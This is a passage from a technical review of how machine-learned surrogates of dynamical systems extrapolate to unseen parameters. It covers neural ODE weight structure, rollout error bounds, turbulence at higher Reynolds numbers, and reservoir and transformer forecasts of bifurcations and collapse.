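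The unwanted values can change the surrogate's long-run behaviour. The eigenvalues of a Jacobian describe how fast small deviations grow or shrink in particular directions, and a fixed point loses stability when one of them crosses a threshold. The unwanted values can shift the eigenvalues in proportion to p, so the surrogate may have a bifurcation that the true system lacks.

The same values also cause errors inside the training range, so training should remove most of them if the data cover enough states. Those that remain must either be too small to matter there or act in directions that the training trajectories rarely cover. A small error in the dependence on p therefore grows with distance, much as in the affine bound.

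As a remedy, Trede and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the entries in W_v, which pushes many of them to zero. They also restrict W_v to a low rank, so that l can change the weights in only a few independent ways. They leave W_c unpenalised because it doesn't change with l.

### Position and stability tied together

The other structural problem concerns fixed points. As a parameter changes, a fixed point can move, and the rate at which nearby states approach it can change. In a physical system, these two changes often follow different laws. A network with one feature ties them together, as a one-variable example shows:

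dz/dt = −(w_c + l w_v) z + (h_c + l h_v)

The model's fixed point is z = (h_c + l h_v) / (w_c + l w_v), and deviations from it shrink at the rate w_c + l w_v. If the true rate grows in proportion to p, l must too, and the model's fixed point then levels off at h_v / w_v. For example, with a rate of l and a numerator of 1 + 2l, the fixed point is 3 when l = 1 and 2.1 when l = 10, and it never falls below 2, even if the true fixed point keeps moving.

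Trede and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that, for large p, the distance of the true fixed point from the origin grows as p^m and the size of its Jacobian grows as p^n, with m different from n. A network with a single feature cannot match both growth rates. If its Jacobian grows at the correct rate, its fixed point moves at most logarithmically in p with tanh units and levels off with ReLU-like units. Adding a hidden layer does not remove this limit.

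The theorem concerns very large p, so it does not give the distance at which forecasts become unreliable. Trede and colleagues add that a mismatch appears immediately outside the range. Even if the network has the correct fixed point and the correct rate of movement at the edge, the true and learned paths curve differently, and the gap grows at least as fast as the square of the distance from the edge. Whether this gap matters at a modest distance depends on the system.

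Giving the network two unrestricted features brings back the first problem, because one physical parameter cannot determine how both features should affect all the weights. Trede and colleagues instead split the feature into l_dyn, which changes only the weights that affect the Jacobian, and l_pos, which changes only the constant terms. Changing the constant terms shifts the dynamics without changing how fast deviations grow. In the one-variable example, the fixed point becomes (h_c + l_pos h_v) / (w_c + l_dyn w_v), so its position and its stability can change separately.

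### Curvature from the time step

A network that forecasts whole steps also has to match the curvature that a finite time step adds to the dependence on p. If the rate of change has the Jacobian J0 + pJ1, the Jacobian for a short step of length Δ is approximately

I + (J0 + pJ1)Δ + ½(J0 + pJ1)²Δ²

where I is the identity matrix. (The full expression also includes terms for how J0 and J1 change during the step.) The last term contains ½p²J1²Δ², which weights that are linear in l cannot reproduce in general. Bending the relation between l and p doesn't solve this in systems with several variables, because it only rescales the same matrix of changes. Neural ODEs avoid the problem by learning the rate of change itself.

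The error from extrapolating in p depends strongly on the time step Δ. For dx/dt = −px and Δ = 1, one step multiplies x by 0.135 at p = 2 and 0.050 at p = 3. A straight line through these factors gives −0.036 at p = 4, where the true factor is 0.018, so the predicted x would change sign. With Δ = 0.1, a line through the factors at p = 2 and p = 3 gives 0.663 at p = 4, close to the true factor of 0.670.

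Trede and colleagues turn this into an estimate of how far a discrete-time network can be trusted. They calculate

R(l) = ½(Ĵ0 − I + lĴ1)²

where Ĵ0 and Ĵ1 are the constant and l-dependent parts of the network's own Jacobian. The reliable range contains every l for which the size of R(l) is at most a chosen tolerance ε. In the decay example, R is (pΔ)²/2. With a tolerance of 0.01, the range extends to p = 1.4 for a step of 0.1 and to p = 14 for a step of 0.01.

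The formula needs no data from outside the training range, but it covers only the error from curvature and assumes that the network has learned the first-order dynamics correctly. Unwanted weights or a misplaced fixed point can ruin a forecast well inside the range the formula gives, so that range is best read as an upper limit.

### Results on the Lorenz and Selkov systems

For the Lorenz tests, Trede and colleagues trained on 16 values of ρ from 5 to 22.5, where every trajectory settles at one of two fixed points. They tested on 30 values up to 35, beyond the onset of chaos at about 24. Neural ODEs with and without the restrictions on W_v did about equally well inside the training range. Outside it, the unrestricted networks failed at the transition to chaos, while the restricted ones reproduced the true dynamics far beyond that point. Recurrent networks gave a similar result at ρ = 29,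 where the restricted version reproduced the chaotic attractor but the unrestricted one settled at a fixed point.

The Selkov system is a two-variable model of oscillations in how cells break down sugar:

dx/dt = −x + ay + x²y
dy/dt = b − ay − x²y

Training used 15 values of the inflow b from 0.8 to 1.1, with a = 0.1, where the system settles at a fixed point. The trajectories were kept short so that they mostly showed the approach to the fixed point. The tests covered b from 0.3 to 0.8. The equations give a repeating cycle for b between about 0.42 and 0.79, and a stable fixed point on either side. The networks with split features correctly predicted the start of the cycle and the return to a fixed point. Networks with one feature, or with two unrestricted ones, did much worse.

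The start of the cycle is a fairly easy test because it lies only 0.01 below the training range. The return to a fixed point is a harder test because it lies 0.38 below, which is more than the width of the range.

For the Selkov system, splitting the feature helped, and adding the restrictions on W_v gave no consistent further improvement. For the Lorenz system, networks with the split feature but no restrictions still diverged, and using both remedies gave the lowest error. This difference fits the roles of the parameters, since b is a constant inflow that shifts the dynamics in the Selkov system, while ρ multiplies a variable in the Lorenz system.

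Neither experiment is a strong test of the time-step problem. For ρ, J1 has only one nonzero entry, which is off the diagonal, so J1² is zero. For b, J1 is zero. The term ½p²J1²Δ² therefore vanishes in both systems. A parameter that sets a damping rate, like p in dx/dt = −px, would be a harder test.

To forecast at a new p with a learned l, Trede and colleagues plot l against the training values of p, fit a power law or a parabola, and extend the curve to the test value. They choose among the curves by holding out a fifth of the training systems at a time. Extending the curve is an extrapolation from about 15 points, so errors in l can also grow with distance from the training range.

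Trede and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes the parameter enters the equations affinely, or at least in a single functional form. Using p² as the parameter makes p and −p indistinguishable. If p and p² appear in separate terms, each needs its own feature, and the extra freedom can bring back spurious bifurcations. Some systems may also not depend sparsely on their parameters, and for those it would be wrong to push most of W_v to zero.

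### Unseen states and unseen parameters

Göring and colleagues prove a more general theorem, but it concerns unseen states instead of unseen parameters. They consider a surrogate trained on only some basins of attraction, where a basin is the set of starting states that lead to one attractor. If the surrogate can represent any smooth dynamics, infinitely many versions of it match the true system perfectly on the training basins but are wrong elsewhere.

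The proof constructs these versions. It starts from the true rate of change f(x) and picks a small region in an unseen basin. Inside that region, a smooth switch Λ(x) replaces f with a different rate of change s(x), which pulls states towards a false fixed point:

g(x) = f(x) + Λ(x)(s(x) − f(x))

Since Λ is zero outside the region, g and f are identical on all the training data. Neither more data from the same basins nor a different training objective can distinguish them, but knowing the form of the equations can. Göring and colleagues also prove that, if the rate of change is a weighted sum of known terms, one trajectory is usually enough to determine the whole system. The exceptions are trajectories on which the terms are redundant, such as a circle of radius 1, where x² + y² always equals 1 and the data cannot separate these terms from a constant.

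The theorem establishes that wrong surrogates fit the data, but not that training will find one. Göring and colleagues tested whether it does on the Duffing system, an oscillator with two stable resting points. Three types of network, trained on four trajectories from one basin, failed on the other basin. The same networks learned both basins when given data from both. The researchers then took networks that had learned both and continued training them on only one. The error on the other basin rose about 20-fold, while the error on the training basin hardly changed.

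Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, found that reservoir computers can do better on the same system. After training on ten trajectories from one basin, the networks correctly predicted the other resting point, but only if the trajectories started far enough out. The resting points are at about 3.2 and −3.2. With starting positions and velocities up to 10 in size, the networks predicted the correct basin except near the boundary. With a limit of 4, they missed the unseen resting point and predicted a false one. A Duffing oscillator that starts with enough energy swings across both resting points before it settles, so data from one basin can contain information about the other. Norton and colleagues agree that data from one region do not determine the dynamics elsewhere. They suggest that the reservoir's training method helps by favouring simple solutions.

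The construction in Göring and colleagues' proof carries over to parameters, but the theorem does not. If p is treated as an additional state variable that never changes, training data at p between 2 and 3 cover a slab of the enlarged state space. A switch Λ(p) that is 0 on this slab and 1 beyond it then produces a surrogate that fits the data perfectly but is wrong outside the slab. However, the theorem assumes that the unseen region is a basin with its own attractor. Since p stays constant along every trajectory, the unseen parameter values do not form such a basin. The retraining experiments also concern basins, and they don't show that training on a narrow parameter range erases what a network has learned about other values.

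The same construction works for interpolation. If no training run lies between p = 2.4 and p = 2.5, a switch confined to that gap makes the surrogate wrong only there. Yet surrogates often forecast well in small gaps, so the fact that wrong functions can fit the data does not by itself explain why extrapolation is harder. Much of the difference comes from smoothness. A network that varies smoothly with p has little room for error in a small gap because it has to match the data on both sides. Beyond the training range, there are data on only one side, so a small error in the slope at the edge can keep growing.

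## Why does a small error at a new parameter grow into a wrong forecast?

A surrogate can be nearly right at every step and still end up far from the truth. Suppose a force stirs a fluid and adds 1 unit to the height of a wave at each step, while viscosity removes a fraction of that height. At the training viscosity, the wave keeps 96% of its height per step, so it settles at 25, where the loss equals the gain. At half that viscosity, it keeps 98% per step and settles at 50.

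Suppose a surrogate keeps using the training rule at the new viscosity. From the true height of 50 it predicts 49, an error of 2%. It then starts from 49 and predicts 48.04. After 50 steps it has reached 28.2, and it eventually settles at 25, half the true height.

The new viscosity also produces new states, such as a wave of height 50, which is twice as high as any settled wave in the training data. A real network may not follow the 96% rule there, so its error could be much larger than 2%. *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026) points out that any rollout takes a network away from the true states it was trained on. At a new parameter value, even the true states differ from the training states, and the network's errors then carry the forecast away from both. Each unfamiliar input can cause a larger error, which makes the next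 input even more unfamiliar.

### How fast errors can add up

Shikhman used a simple bound to explain why rollouts failed in the stress test of 750 networks. Let x_j be the true state after j steps at some fixed parameter value, x̂_j the forecast, and e_j the distance between them. Let ε be the largest one-step error, and let L be the largest factor by which the surrogate f can stretch the distance between two states in one step. Then

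e_m ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(m−1))

The proof splits each new error into two parts:

e_(j+1) = |f(x̂_j) − F(x_j)| ≤ |f(x̂_j) − f(x_j)| + |f(x_j) − F(x_j)| ≤ L e_j + ε

At each step, the surrogate multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds a new error of at most ε. The forecast starts from the true state, so e_0 = 0, e_1 ≤ ε, e_2 ≤ ε(1 + L), and so on. In the stirring example, ε is 1 and L is 0.96, and the error equals the bound at every step, rising towards 25.

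The table shows the bound for ε = 0.01.

| L | After 10 steps | After 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1.05 | 0.13 | 3.5 |
| 1.10 | 0.16 | 30 |

Over long rollouts, L matters more than ε. At L = 1.05, halving ε lowers the 60-step bound from 3.5 to 1.8, while reducing L to 1.02 instead lowers it to 1.1. If the states are about 1 in size, a bound of 3.5 is not useful, because a forecast of zeros has an error of only about 1.

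The bound also requires a single ε and a single L that hold over a region containing every state in both the true run and the forecast. An ordinary test set gives only an average error, and only on true states at the training parameter values. At a new value the rule changes, the true run visits different states, and the forecast drifts away from those. The inequality still holds with the ε and L that apply there, but the test set does not measure them. In the stirring example, ε is 0 at the training viscosity and 1 at the new one.

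The proof also works with the roles of the two maps swapped:

e_(j+1) ≤ |f(x̂_j) − F(x̂_j)| + |F(x̂_j) − F(x_j)|

In this version, the true system amplifies the old error, and the new error is the one the surrogate makes when it steps forward from its own prediction. If a forecast's error grows faster than the true system would amplify it, the excess must come from these new errors.

### Errors that the true system would not amplify

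Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attractor*, measured both kinds of stretching in three-dimensional turbulence. They trained a U-Net on single steps, then added small disturbances to true states and compared how the solver and the network changed those disturbances in one step. A stretching factor below 1 means the disturbance shrinks.

| Disturbance | Solver | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
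| Random fine-scale noise | 0.42 | 1.04 |
| The shape of the network's own error | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| The worst direction found for each | 1.04 | 2.86 |

The second row alone makes a large difference. The U-Net's one-step error was about 5%. If errors of that size always added up and grew by a factor of 1.06 per step, the total error would pass 100% after 14 steps. With a factor of 0.94, it would level off at 83%.

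In the median rollout, the energy of the U-Net's forecast left a generous physical range after 21 steps, about the time a large eddy takes to turn over. Chaos cannot explain so early a failure, because in that time the true flow would multiply a 5% error by only about e, to 14%. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (Duraisamy, 2026) reports a similar result for the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, where the errors of every network tested grew faster than the largest Lyapunov exponent implies, typically by a factor of a few.

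Across seven versions of their surrogate, Dai and colleagues found that those with larger worst-case stretching tended to fail earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.93, though seven is a small sample. One-step error was a poor guide to how long a version lasted. The version that lasted longest, also trained on the solver's answers at states away from the attractor, had a one-step error 1.7 times that of the original U-Net.

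These rollouts all ran at the training parameters, so the surrogate's own drift was enough to cause the failures. Training on some of the missing states may only move the failure elsewhere. In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026), a surrogate's error in one variable grew about fortyfold over eight steps. Training on short rollouts from two cells in the dense core of the simulation kept the error flat there and doubled how long the coupled simulation ran, but the simulation then failed in a low-density outer cell.

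### A tenfold jump in Reynolds number

Shi (2026), in *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers*, tested what happens when the parameter changes as well. Shi trained networks on 4,000 simulations of a stirred two-dimensional fluid, on a 64 by 64 grid, at a Reynolds number of about 1,000, then tested them on 500 simulations at about 10,000. The networks received ten frames and forecast the next ten, one at a time. They were not given the viscosity, and training at a single Reynolds number gave them no reason to infer it from the frames.

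Shi also tested methods with no learned forecaster. Persistence repeats the last known frame. Nearest-neighbour copying searches the training simulations for the frame most like the current one and copies the frame that followed it. A third method, ConvAE-Relay, compresses each frame to 64 numbers with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input. The method then finds the closest match among 156,000 compressed training frames and adds the change that followed that match to the current frame.

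The table gives the average relative L2 errors over the ten forecast frames, in percent. The dashes mark combinations without a reported result.

| Method | Re 1,000 | Re 10,000 | Re 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | – | 61.1 | 64.9 |
| Fourier neural operator | 1.1 | 46.7 | 63.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour copying | – | 41.0 | – |
| ConvAE-Relay | – | 38.3 | 65.7 |
| U-Net | 3.0 | 34.7 | 58.9 |

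The Fourier neural operator was the more accurate of the two learned forecasters at the training Reynolds number of 1,000, but at 10,000 it did worse than copying old frames. Increasing the U-Net's training from 10 to 50 passes through the data cut its error at 1,000 from 3.3% to 1.5% but left its error at 10,000 unchanged at 33.9%.

To find out how much of the error came from drift, Shi ran an oracle test. At each step, ConvAE-Relay searched for a match to the true frame, which it would not have in real use, instead of to its own forecast. The error fell from 38.3% to 26.5%, so Shi attributes about 12 percentage points to drift. In the oracle test, the changes borrowed from the training flow pointed in roughly the right direction. Their cosine similarity to the true changes was about 0.84 at all ten steps (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Without the oracle, the similarity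 fell from 0.84 to −0.07 by the tenth step.

The borrowed changes were also too small, averaging 41% of the true size, because the flow at 10,000 fluctuates more strongly. Doubling them reduced the oracle error to 24.3%, and scaling each to its true size reduced it to 23.3%. The remaining error comes from changes that point in the wrong direction even when the match is based on the true frame.

Past frames helped only when they were accurate. Matching on ten true frames gave an error of 22.8%, but matching on ten predicted frames gave 43.3%, worse than matching on one.

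At a Reynolds number of 100,000, ConvAE-Relay did worse than persistence, and the U-Net was only six points better than it. Shi attributes this to the training flow no longer containing states similar enough to match. A longer forecast had a similar effect at a Reynolds number of 10,000. Over 20 steps instead of ten, ConvAE-Relay's error was 66.6%, against 68.5% for persistence.

Shi concludes that methods which represent a flow locally and at several scales transfer better, but the evidence for this is limited. All the tests use one benchmark, and Shi does not claim that the results hold beyond it. The U-Net had 7.8 million weights and the Fourier neural operator 0.47 million, and Shi did not tune them equally. Changing the U-Net's batch size and one other training setting lowered its error at Reynolds number 10,000 from 37.1% to 33.9%. A local convolutional network without the U-Net's links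 between scales had an error of 48.8%, so working locally was not enough alone. Shi ran the oracle test only at the new Reynolds number, so it does not show how much ConvAE-Relay would have drifted at the old one.

### Finer scales than the training data contain

According to Duraisamy, the ratio between the largest and smallest eddies in turbulence grows as the Reynolds number to the power ¾, so a tenfold increase in Reynolds number makes the smallest eddies about 5.6 times smaller. Suppose 20 wavelengths of the smallest eddies fit across the domain in the training flow. At ten times the Reynolds number, about 112 would fit, but a grid with 64 points per side can represent at most 32.

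Such a grid sets a lower limit on the error. Shikhman proves that if a surrogate outputs only frequencies up to some N, its expected squared error is the error on those frequencies plus the true solution's energy above N. More training can reduce only the first term, and the second usually grows as viscosity falls.

Even a modest parameter change can add structures that the training data lack. In *Predicting subsurface turbulence statistics from free-surface observations across flow regimes* (2026), the flow with the higher Reynolds number has structures less than half the size of the smallest in the training flow. A surrogate may then predict the broad pattern correctly but get the details wrong. *Modeling Fluid Dynamics with Physics Pre-trained Operator Learning* (2025) reports errors that rose from 0.30 to 0.44 as the Reynolds number moved further above the training range. The forecasts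 kept the large-scale layout but distorted vortex cores and made fine details too smooth or too noisy.

Networks also tend to learn coarse patterns before fine ones, which is called spectral bias. Duraisamy trained a small network on a sum of four sine waves of equal height. The wave with 15 cycles took 158 times as many training steps to learn as the wave with one cycle. In turbulence the fine waves are also much weaker, so learning them reduces the usual training loss very little. Leaving out a wave with 1% of the main wave's height adds 0.01% as much squared error as leaving out the main wave. In the U-Net of Dai and colleagues, the error at the smallest scales reached 304% of the true signal there.

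Researchers disagree on whether spectral bias is the reason rollouts fail. Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, call it a universal cause of instability. In their account, the network gets the small scales wrong at the first step, and because the scales interact, the error spreads to the large ones. Too much fine-scale energy makes the forecast blow up, and too little leaves it stable but unphysical. They acknowledge that spectral bias may not explain the instability of GraphCast, a weather model whose fine-scale error stayed roughly constant.

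The turbulence results of Dai and colleagues suggest that fine-scale errors play a narrower role. Their longest-lasting surrogate kept the original training objective and still did not damp fine-scale noise the way the solver does, yet its median time to failure rose from 21 steps to 721. They conclude that fine-scale errors spoiled a rollout's statistics but did not determine when it failed. In Shi's test, too, the relative error at the tenth step was larger at large scales than at small ones, though the errors may have started at small scales and spread by then.

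Giving a network more frequencies does not by itself help it use them. Xie and Luo (2026), in *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators*, trained a Fourier neural operator to map a wave's starting shape to its shape at a fixed later time, in a single step. Its relative error was 0.20 on familiar starting shapes and 1.36 on shapes with higher frequencies than any in training. Keeping 32 frequencies instead of 16 raised the error on the higher-frequency shapes to 1.47, and keeping only 8 lowered it to 1.30. This is probably because training data with only low frequencies do not determine how the network should treat high ones.

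A user can sometimes detect the problem from the input, without knowing the right answer. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, trained a surrogate for the Poisson equation, which has no time dependence, on inputs limited to a band of low frequencies. When they added higher frequencies to the test inputs, the error had a correlation of 0.94 with the input's energy outside the training band, but only 0.31 with a prediction based on the surrogate's accuracy inside the band. This check is harder to use for a rollout, because the user has only the starting state and the fine eddies may form later.

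Fine scales matter less if the surrogate does not have to forecast the whole flow. In *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence* (2026), a network supplies only the effect of unresolved eddies to a solver on a coarse grid. After training at one Reynolds number, the network worked at one 15 times higher without new data. The two flows look very similar at the scales the coarse grid resolves.

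### When even a perfect model drifts

A surrogate that reproduces a chaotic system's dynamics must also amplify small errors. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) points out that for such a surrogate, L cannot be smaller than e^(λΔt), where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent and Δt is the time step. For the Lorenz system, λ is about 0.9, so L is at least 1.046 with a time step of 0.05. This is close to the 1.05 in the example where the error reached 3.5 after 60 steps.

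The same limit applies to solvers. Dai and colleagues ran two accurate simulations from initial states that differed by 0.1%. The correlation between them stayed above 0.9 for seven turnover times and fell below 0.5 after ten. Once two such flows are uncorrelated, the relative L2 error between them levels off at about 1.41 for a field that fluctuates around zero, whereas a forecast of zero everywhere would score 1. From then on, only long-run statistics are a useful test of a forecast.

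A surrogate tested at a new parameter value has to be compared with the true statistics at that value. In the stirring example, the surrogate settles at a height of 25, which is stable, plausible and correct for the training viscosity, but wrong for the new one.

Duraisamy warns that a surrogate can reproduce the average behaviour of a chaotic flow without any skill at predicting the next state. According to *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations* (2026), making each prediction depend less on the current state keeps a rollout closer to the long-run distribution but makes the changes from one step to the next less accurate.

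## Can a surrogate forecast a regime change it was never shown?

The hardest test of parameter extrapolation puts a bifurcation between the training and test parameters. For example, a surrogate might train on populations that settle at a steady size, then have to forecast populations that oscillate or die out. A surrogate that repeats the nearest training behaviour fails this test, however small the change in the parameter. A surrogate can also predict the regime change but misplace the critical value, or get both right but wrongly predict the behaviour after the change.

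Researchers have reported successes since 2019. In 2026, two studies of transformers reached opposite conclusions.

### Early successes

Tan (2019), in *Simulating extrapolated dynamics with parameterization networks*, trained a small network on the logistic map at 171 growth rates from 0 to 3.4, a range that includes the first period doubling at 3 but not the second at 3.449. The network infers a set of numbers representing the growth rate from the first two states and keeps them fixed for the rest of the rollout, so that errors in later states cannot corrupt them. Beyond 3.4, the network's predicted population went through further doublings and became chaotic at 3.5685, close to the true value of 3.56995.

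Tan chose the network's settings by their error at a growth rate of 3.56, outside the training range, so the test region influenced the design. Tan called the results "a lot less fantastical than they appear to be". The long-run behaviour changes abruptly with the growth rate, but the rule is always a parabola, so the network only had to extend a family of parabolas.

Reservoir computers with a parameter input were soon forecasting behavior beyond a bifurcation too. Kim, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching Recurrent Neural Networks to Modify Chaotic Memories by Example*, trained one on the Lorenz system at ρ = 21, 22, 23 and 24, using runs that settle at one of two fixed points. Both points lose stability at about 24.7, and beyond that value the reservoir produced the two-winged chaotic flow. Kong, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system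 collapse*, instead trained reservoirs on systems that were still oscillating and used them to anticipate collapse. Their supplement discusses how sensitive the method is to its settings.

### How a reservoir acquires its own bifurcation

A trained reservoir that runs on its own outputs is a map from one hidden state h to the next. In the simplest version, the predicted state is a weighted sum of the hidden values, so the output weights can be merged with the fixed connections:

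h(t+1) = (1 − a) h(t) + a tanh(Λ h(t) + Ω(p))

Here Λ combines the fixed connections with the trained output weights, and Ω(p) is an offset that moves along a straight line as p changes. Although p affects only the offset, it can change the stability of a fixed point. The tanh curve is steep near zero and flat far from it, so moving the offset changes how strongly each unit passes on a small deviation. The Jacobian at a fixed point is

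J = (1 − a) I + a D Λ

where D is a diagonal matrix of the tanh slopes. The fixed point is stable as long as every eigenvalue of J lies inside the circle of radius 1 in the complex plane.

Sisodia and Jalan (2024), in *Dynamical analysis of a parameter-aware reservoir computer*, tracked these eigenvalues for a pair of coupled oscillators. The true system is steady at coupling strengths from 1 to 3.6 and oscillates above 3.6. They trained a reservoir of 300 units at 3.65, 3.7 and 3.75, all on the oscillating side. In the trained reservoir, one pair of eigenvalues crossed the unit circle at 3.62, and the crossing angle matched the frequency of the true oscillation. A reservoir of 50 units made poor forecasts, and its eigenvalues showed no such bifurcation.

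The same approach explains some collapses. At a growth rate of 4, the chaotic attractor of the logistic map grows until it touches the unstable fixed point at zero. Beyond 4, the population behaves chaotically for a while and then escapes. This is a boundary crisis, in which an attractor disappears because it has reached the edge of its basin. *Dynamics of reservoir computing for crises prediction* (Sisodia and Jalan, 2025) trained a 400-unit reservoir on chaotic runs at growth rates of 3.92, 3.93, 3.94 and 3.95. The reservoir's attractor collided with one of the reservoir's unstable fixed points at a growth rate of about 3.9985 and disappeared.

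The reservoir did not reproduce the behavior after the crisis, where true trajectories run off to minus infinity. Its trajectories settled at a stable fixed point that the logistic map does not have. When the training values were spaced more widely, from 3.8 to 3.95, the reservoir still produced the crisis, but a cycle of two values followed it.

The reservoir did capture how long a population survives past the crisis. At a growth rate of 4 + δ, a population escapes when it lands close enough to 0.5 for the next value to exceed 1. That window is about √(δ/4) wide, so the average survival time is proportional to 1/√δ, or about 30 steps at 4.01 and 300 at 4.0001. The reservoir's rule has a similar parabolic peak, so its survival times scale the same way. A rollout just past a critical value can therefore look normal because it is too short.

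### Transformers and reservoirs on system collapse

*Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (Zhai, Grebogi and Lai, May 2026) compared the two kinds of network on four systems that undergo crises. In a three-species food chain, the predator dies out when the environment's carrying capacity rises above 0.99976. In an electrical grid, the voltage collapses when demand becomes too high. The other two systems are the Ikeda map, which describes a laser pulse in an optical cavity, and the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, whose chaotic ripples turn into a regular travelling wave.

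Each network trained on three parameter values at which the system keeps fluctuating. It received the parameter as an extra input channel and learned to predict one step ahead. The reservoirs had at most 1,000 units, while the transformers had about 5 million weights and could use up to 512 past states. Both forecast accurately over several oscillations at the training values, although the reservoirs had smaller errors.

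Zhai and colleagues trained 50 models of each kind for the food chain, the grid and the Ikeda map, and started 20 rollouts from each model, making 1,000 trials. In every trial they raised the parameter step by step from just above the true critical value and recorded where the forecast first collapsed. The table gives the share of trials with a collapse and the average parameter value at which it occurred.

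| System | Training values | True critical value | Reservoir | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.99976 | 100%, at 0.99986 | 38%, at 1.150 |
| Electrical grid | 2.98968, 2.98973, 2.98978 | 2.98983 | 100%, at 2.98983 | 0.1%, at 3.026 |
| Ikeda map | 0.91, 0.94, 0.97 | 1.0027 | 100%, at 1.0073 | 0% |
| Kuramoto-Sivashinsky | 196, 197, 198 | 200.04 | 94%, at 200.16 | 30%, at 200.33 |

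The reservoirs were far better on all four systems. Even when the food-chain transformers predicted a collapse, they put it about eight training-range widths above the highest training value, while the true collapse is only half a width above. The distance to the true regime change is similar for the grid and the Ikeda map, and about one width for the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation. If a surrogate's predictions are linear in p, its largest possible one-step error only doubles or triples at such distances, so distance alone does not explain the failures.

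The transformers' forecasts usually kept oscillating as they had at the training values. Adding a constant offset to the transformers' parameter input, like the one in the reservoirs, changed the success rates to 0%, 2% and 0% on the first three systems. Two large pretrained forecasting models also failed on the food chain. PANDA, trained on 20,000 chaotic systems, predicted several cycles well but could not sustain the attractor. Chronos-2, a general time-series model, was less accurate.

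### The search ranges and the reservoirs' settings

Zhai and colleagues searched a wider range of parameter values for the transformers than for the reservoirs, because the transformers responded less to the parameter. This gave the transformers more chances to collapse, and any collapse in the range counted, however far from the true critical value. But a collapse counted only if the state dropped suddenly below its oscillating range. Forecasts that went straight to a constant value at a large parameter did not count, which may have excluded some transformer runs.

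The starting point of the search matters more, because each search began just above the true critical value. A network that collapsed too early would seem to collapse almost exactly on time, so the table cannot show whether any reservoir predicted a collapse in a system that was still safe.

Zhai and colleagues also tuned the two kinds of network by different amounts. They chose the reservoir's eight main settings, such as its size, the strength of its internal connections and the gain on the parameter input, separately for each system. They did this by Bayesian optimisation, an automated search that uses earlier results to pick the next settings to try, but they do not specify the parameter values of the validation data. For the transformers, they used the same settings on the first three systems, which they chose by comparing the forecasting accuracy of four sizes. None of the other sizes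 predicted collapse any better.

A later study from the same laboratory shows how much the reservoir settings matter. Rao and colleagues trained reservoirs on the Ikeda map at the same three parameter values, but chose the settings without using data from beyond the critical value. They tried 600 combinations and kept the one whose long rollouts best matched the distribution of states in held-out data at the training values. They then tested 24 reservoirs with different random connections, scanning values from 0.98 to 1.03.

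These reservoirs were much less reliable. Up to 29% of them collapsed just below the critical value, where the true map never does, and 5 of the 24 never collapsed anywhere in the scan. The median estimate of the critical value was 1.004, close to the true 1.0027, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.996 to 1.019. Survival times were accurate only to within an order of magnitude. At 1.03, the reservoirs that collapsed lasted 710 steps on average, compared with 230 for the true map.

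Rao and colleagues also tried settings tuned on the true map's collapses, which a user could not know in advance. The parameter value at which half of the reservoirs collapsed within 5,000 steps moved from 1.010 to about 1.001. This is closer to the critical value but no closer to the true map's own halfway point, which is 1.006 because some runs survive longer than 5,000 steps. Rao and colleagues conclude that the choice of settings is a dominant source of uncertainty, and that forecasters should report the spread across many reservoirs. The perfect score on the Ikeda map in the transformer comparison is therefore probably too optimistic for a system whose collapse nobody has observed.

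### A small transformer that finds the doublings

In September 2026, *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* reported the opposite result for transformers. Its transformer had only 8,304 weights and was trained on the logistic map at growth rates from 2 to 3, where every population settles at one value. Each of the 20,000 training updates used 512 new growth rates and random starting populations, followed for about five steps on average. During rollouts, the network received only the growth rate and the current state.

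Beyond the training range, the transformer's predicted population cycled through 2 values, then 4, then 8, and so on up to 128. The test searched rollouts for doublings without using the known critical values, then solved for the exact point at which each cycle became unstable. The table compares some of these points with those of the true map and of a plain fully connected network of similar size.

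| Change in cycle length | True map | Transformer | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 3.0000 | 2.9692 | 2.9880 |
| 2 to 4 | 3.4495 | 3.3927 | 3.4523 |
| 4 to 8 | 3.5441 | 3.4849 | 3.5573 |
| 64 to 128 | 3.5699 | 3.5103 | 3.5864 |

The transformer reproduced the sequence of doublings but shifted it downward. Its first doubling came at 2.969, so it already oscillated at the top of its training range. Training with two other random seeds moved the sequence in different directions, by up to 0.036 upward and 0.020 downward. The last doublings are too close together to resolve at the network's ordinary numerical precision, so the analysis used more digits.

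The gap between successive doublings shrinks by a factor that approaches 4.669, the Feigenbaum constant. The transformer's last ratio was 4.6687, against 4.6691 for the true map at the same stage. This match is weaker evidence of an accurate surrogate than it seems, because every smooth one-humped map with a quadratic peak approaches the same constant under standard conditions, so a network that learns a slightly wrong hump will still get the ratio right.

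A further experiment, which trained the same type of transformer on the map 1 − μ|x|⁴, confirms this. The map's flatter peak gives a ratio of about 7.285. The true map went through six verified doublings, but the network produced only one because it had learned a hump with an ordinary quadratic peak.

The logistic map was also an easy case for other methods. A cubic polynomial in x and r, fitted by linear regression, forecast the long-run distribution as accurately as the sampling allowed. Beyond the training range, its forecast had a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.002 from the true distribution, compared with 0.028 for the transformer and 0.023 for the fully connected network. The polynomial includes rx and rx², the only terms in the true rule.

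### One-step error and the place of the doublings

The sequence of doublings appeared early in training. The transformer had none after 2,000 updates, one after 3,000 and three after 4,000, when the first still occurred at a parameter value of about 3.32. From 6,000 to 10,000 updates, a coarse scan still found three doublings, while the one-step error beyond the training range fell and the long-run distribution got worse.

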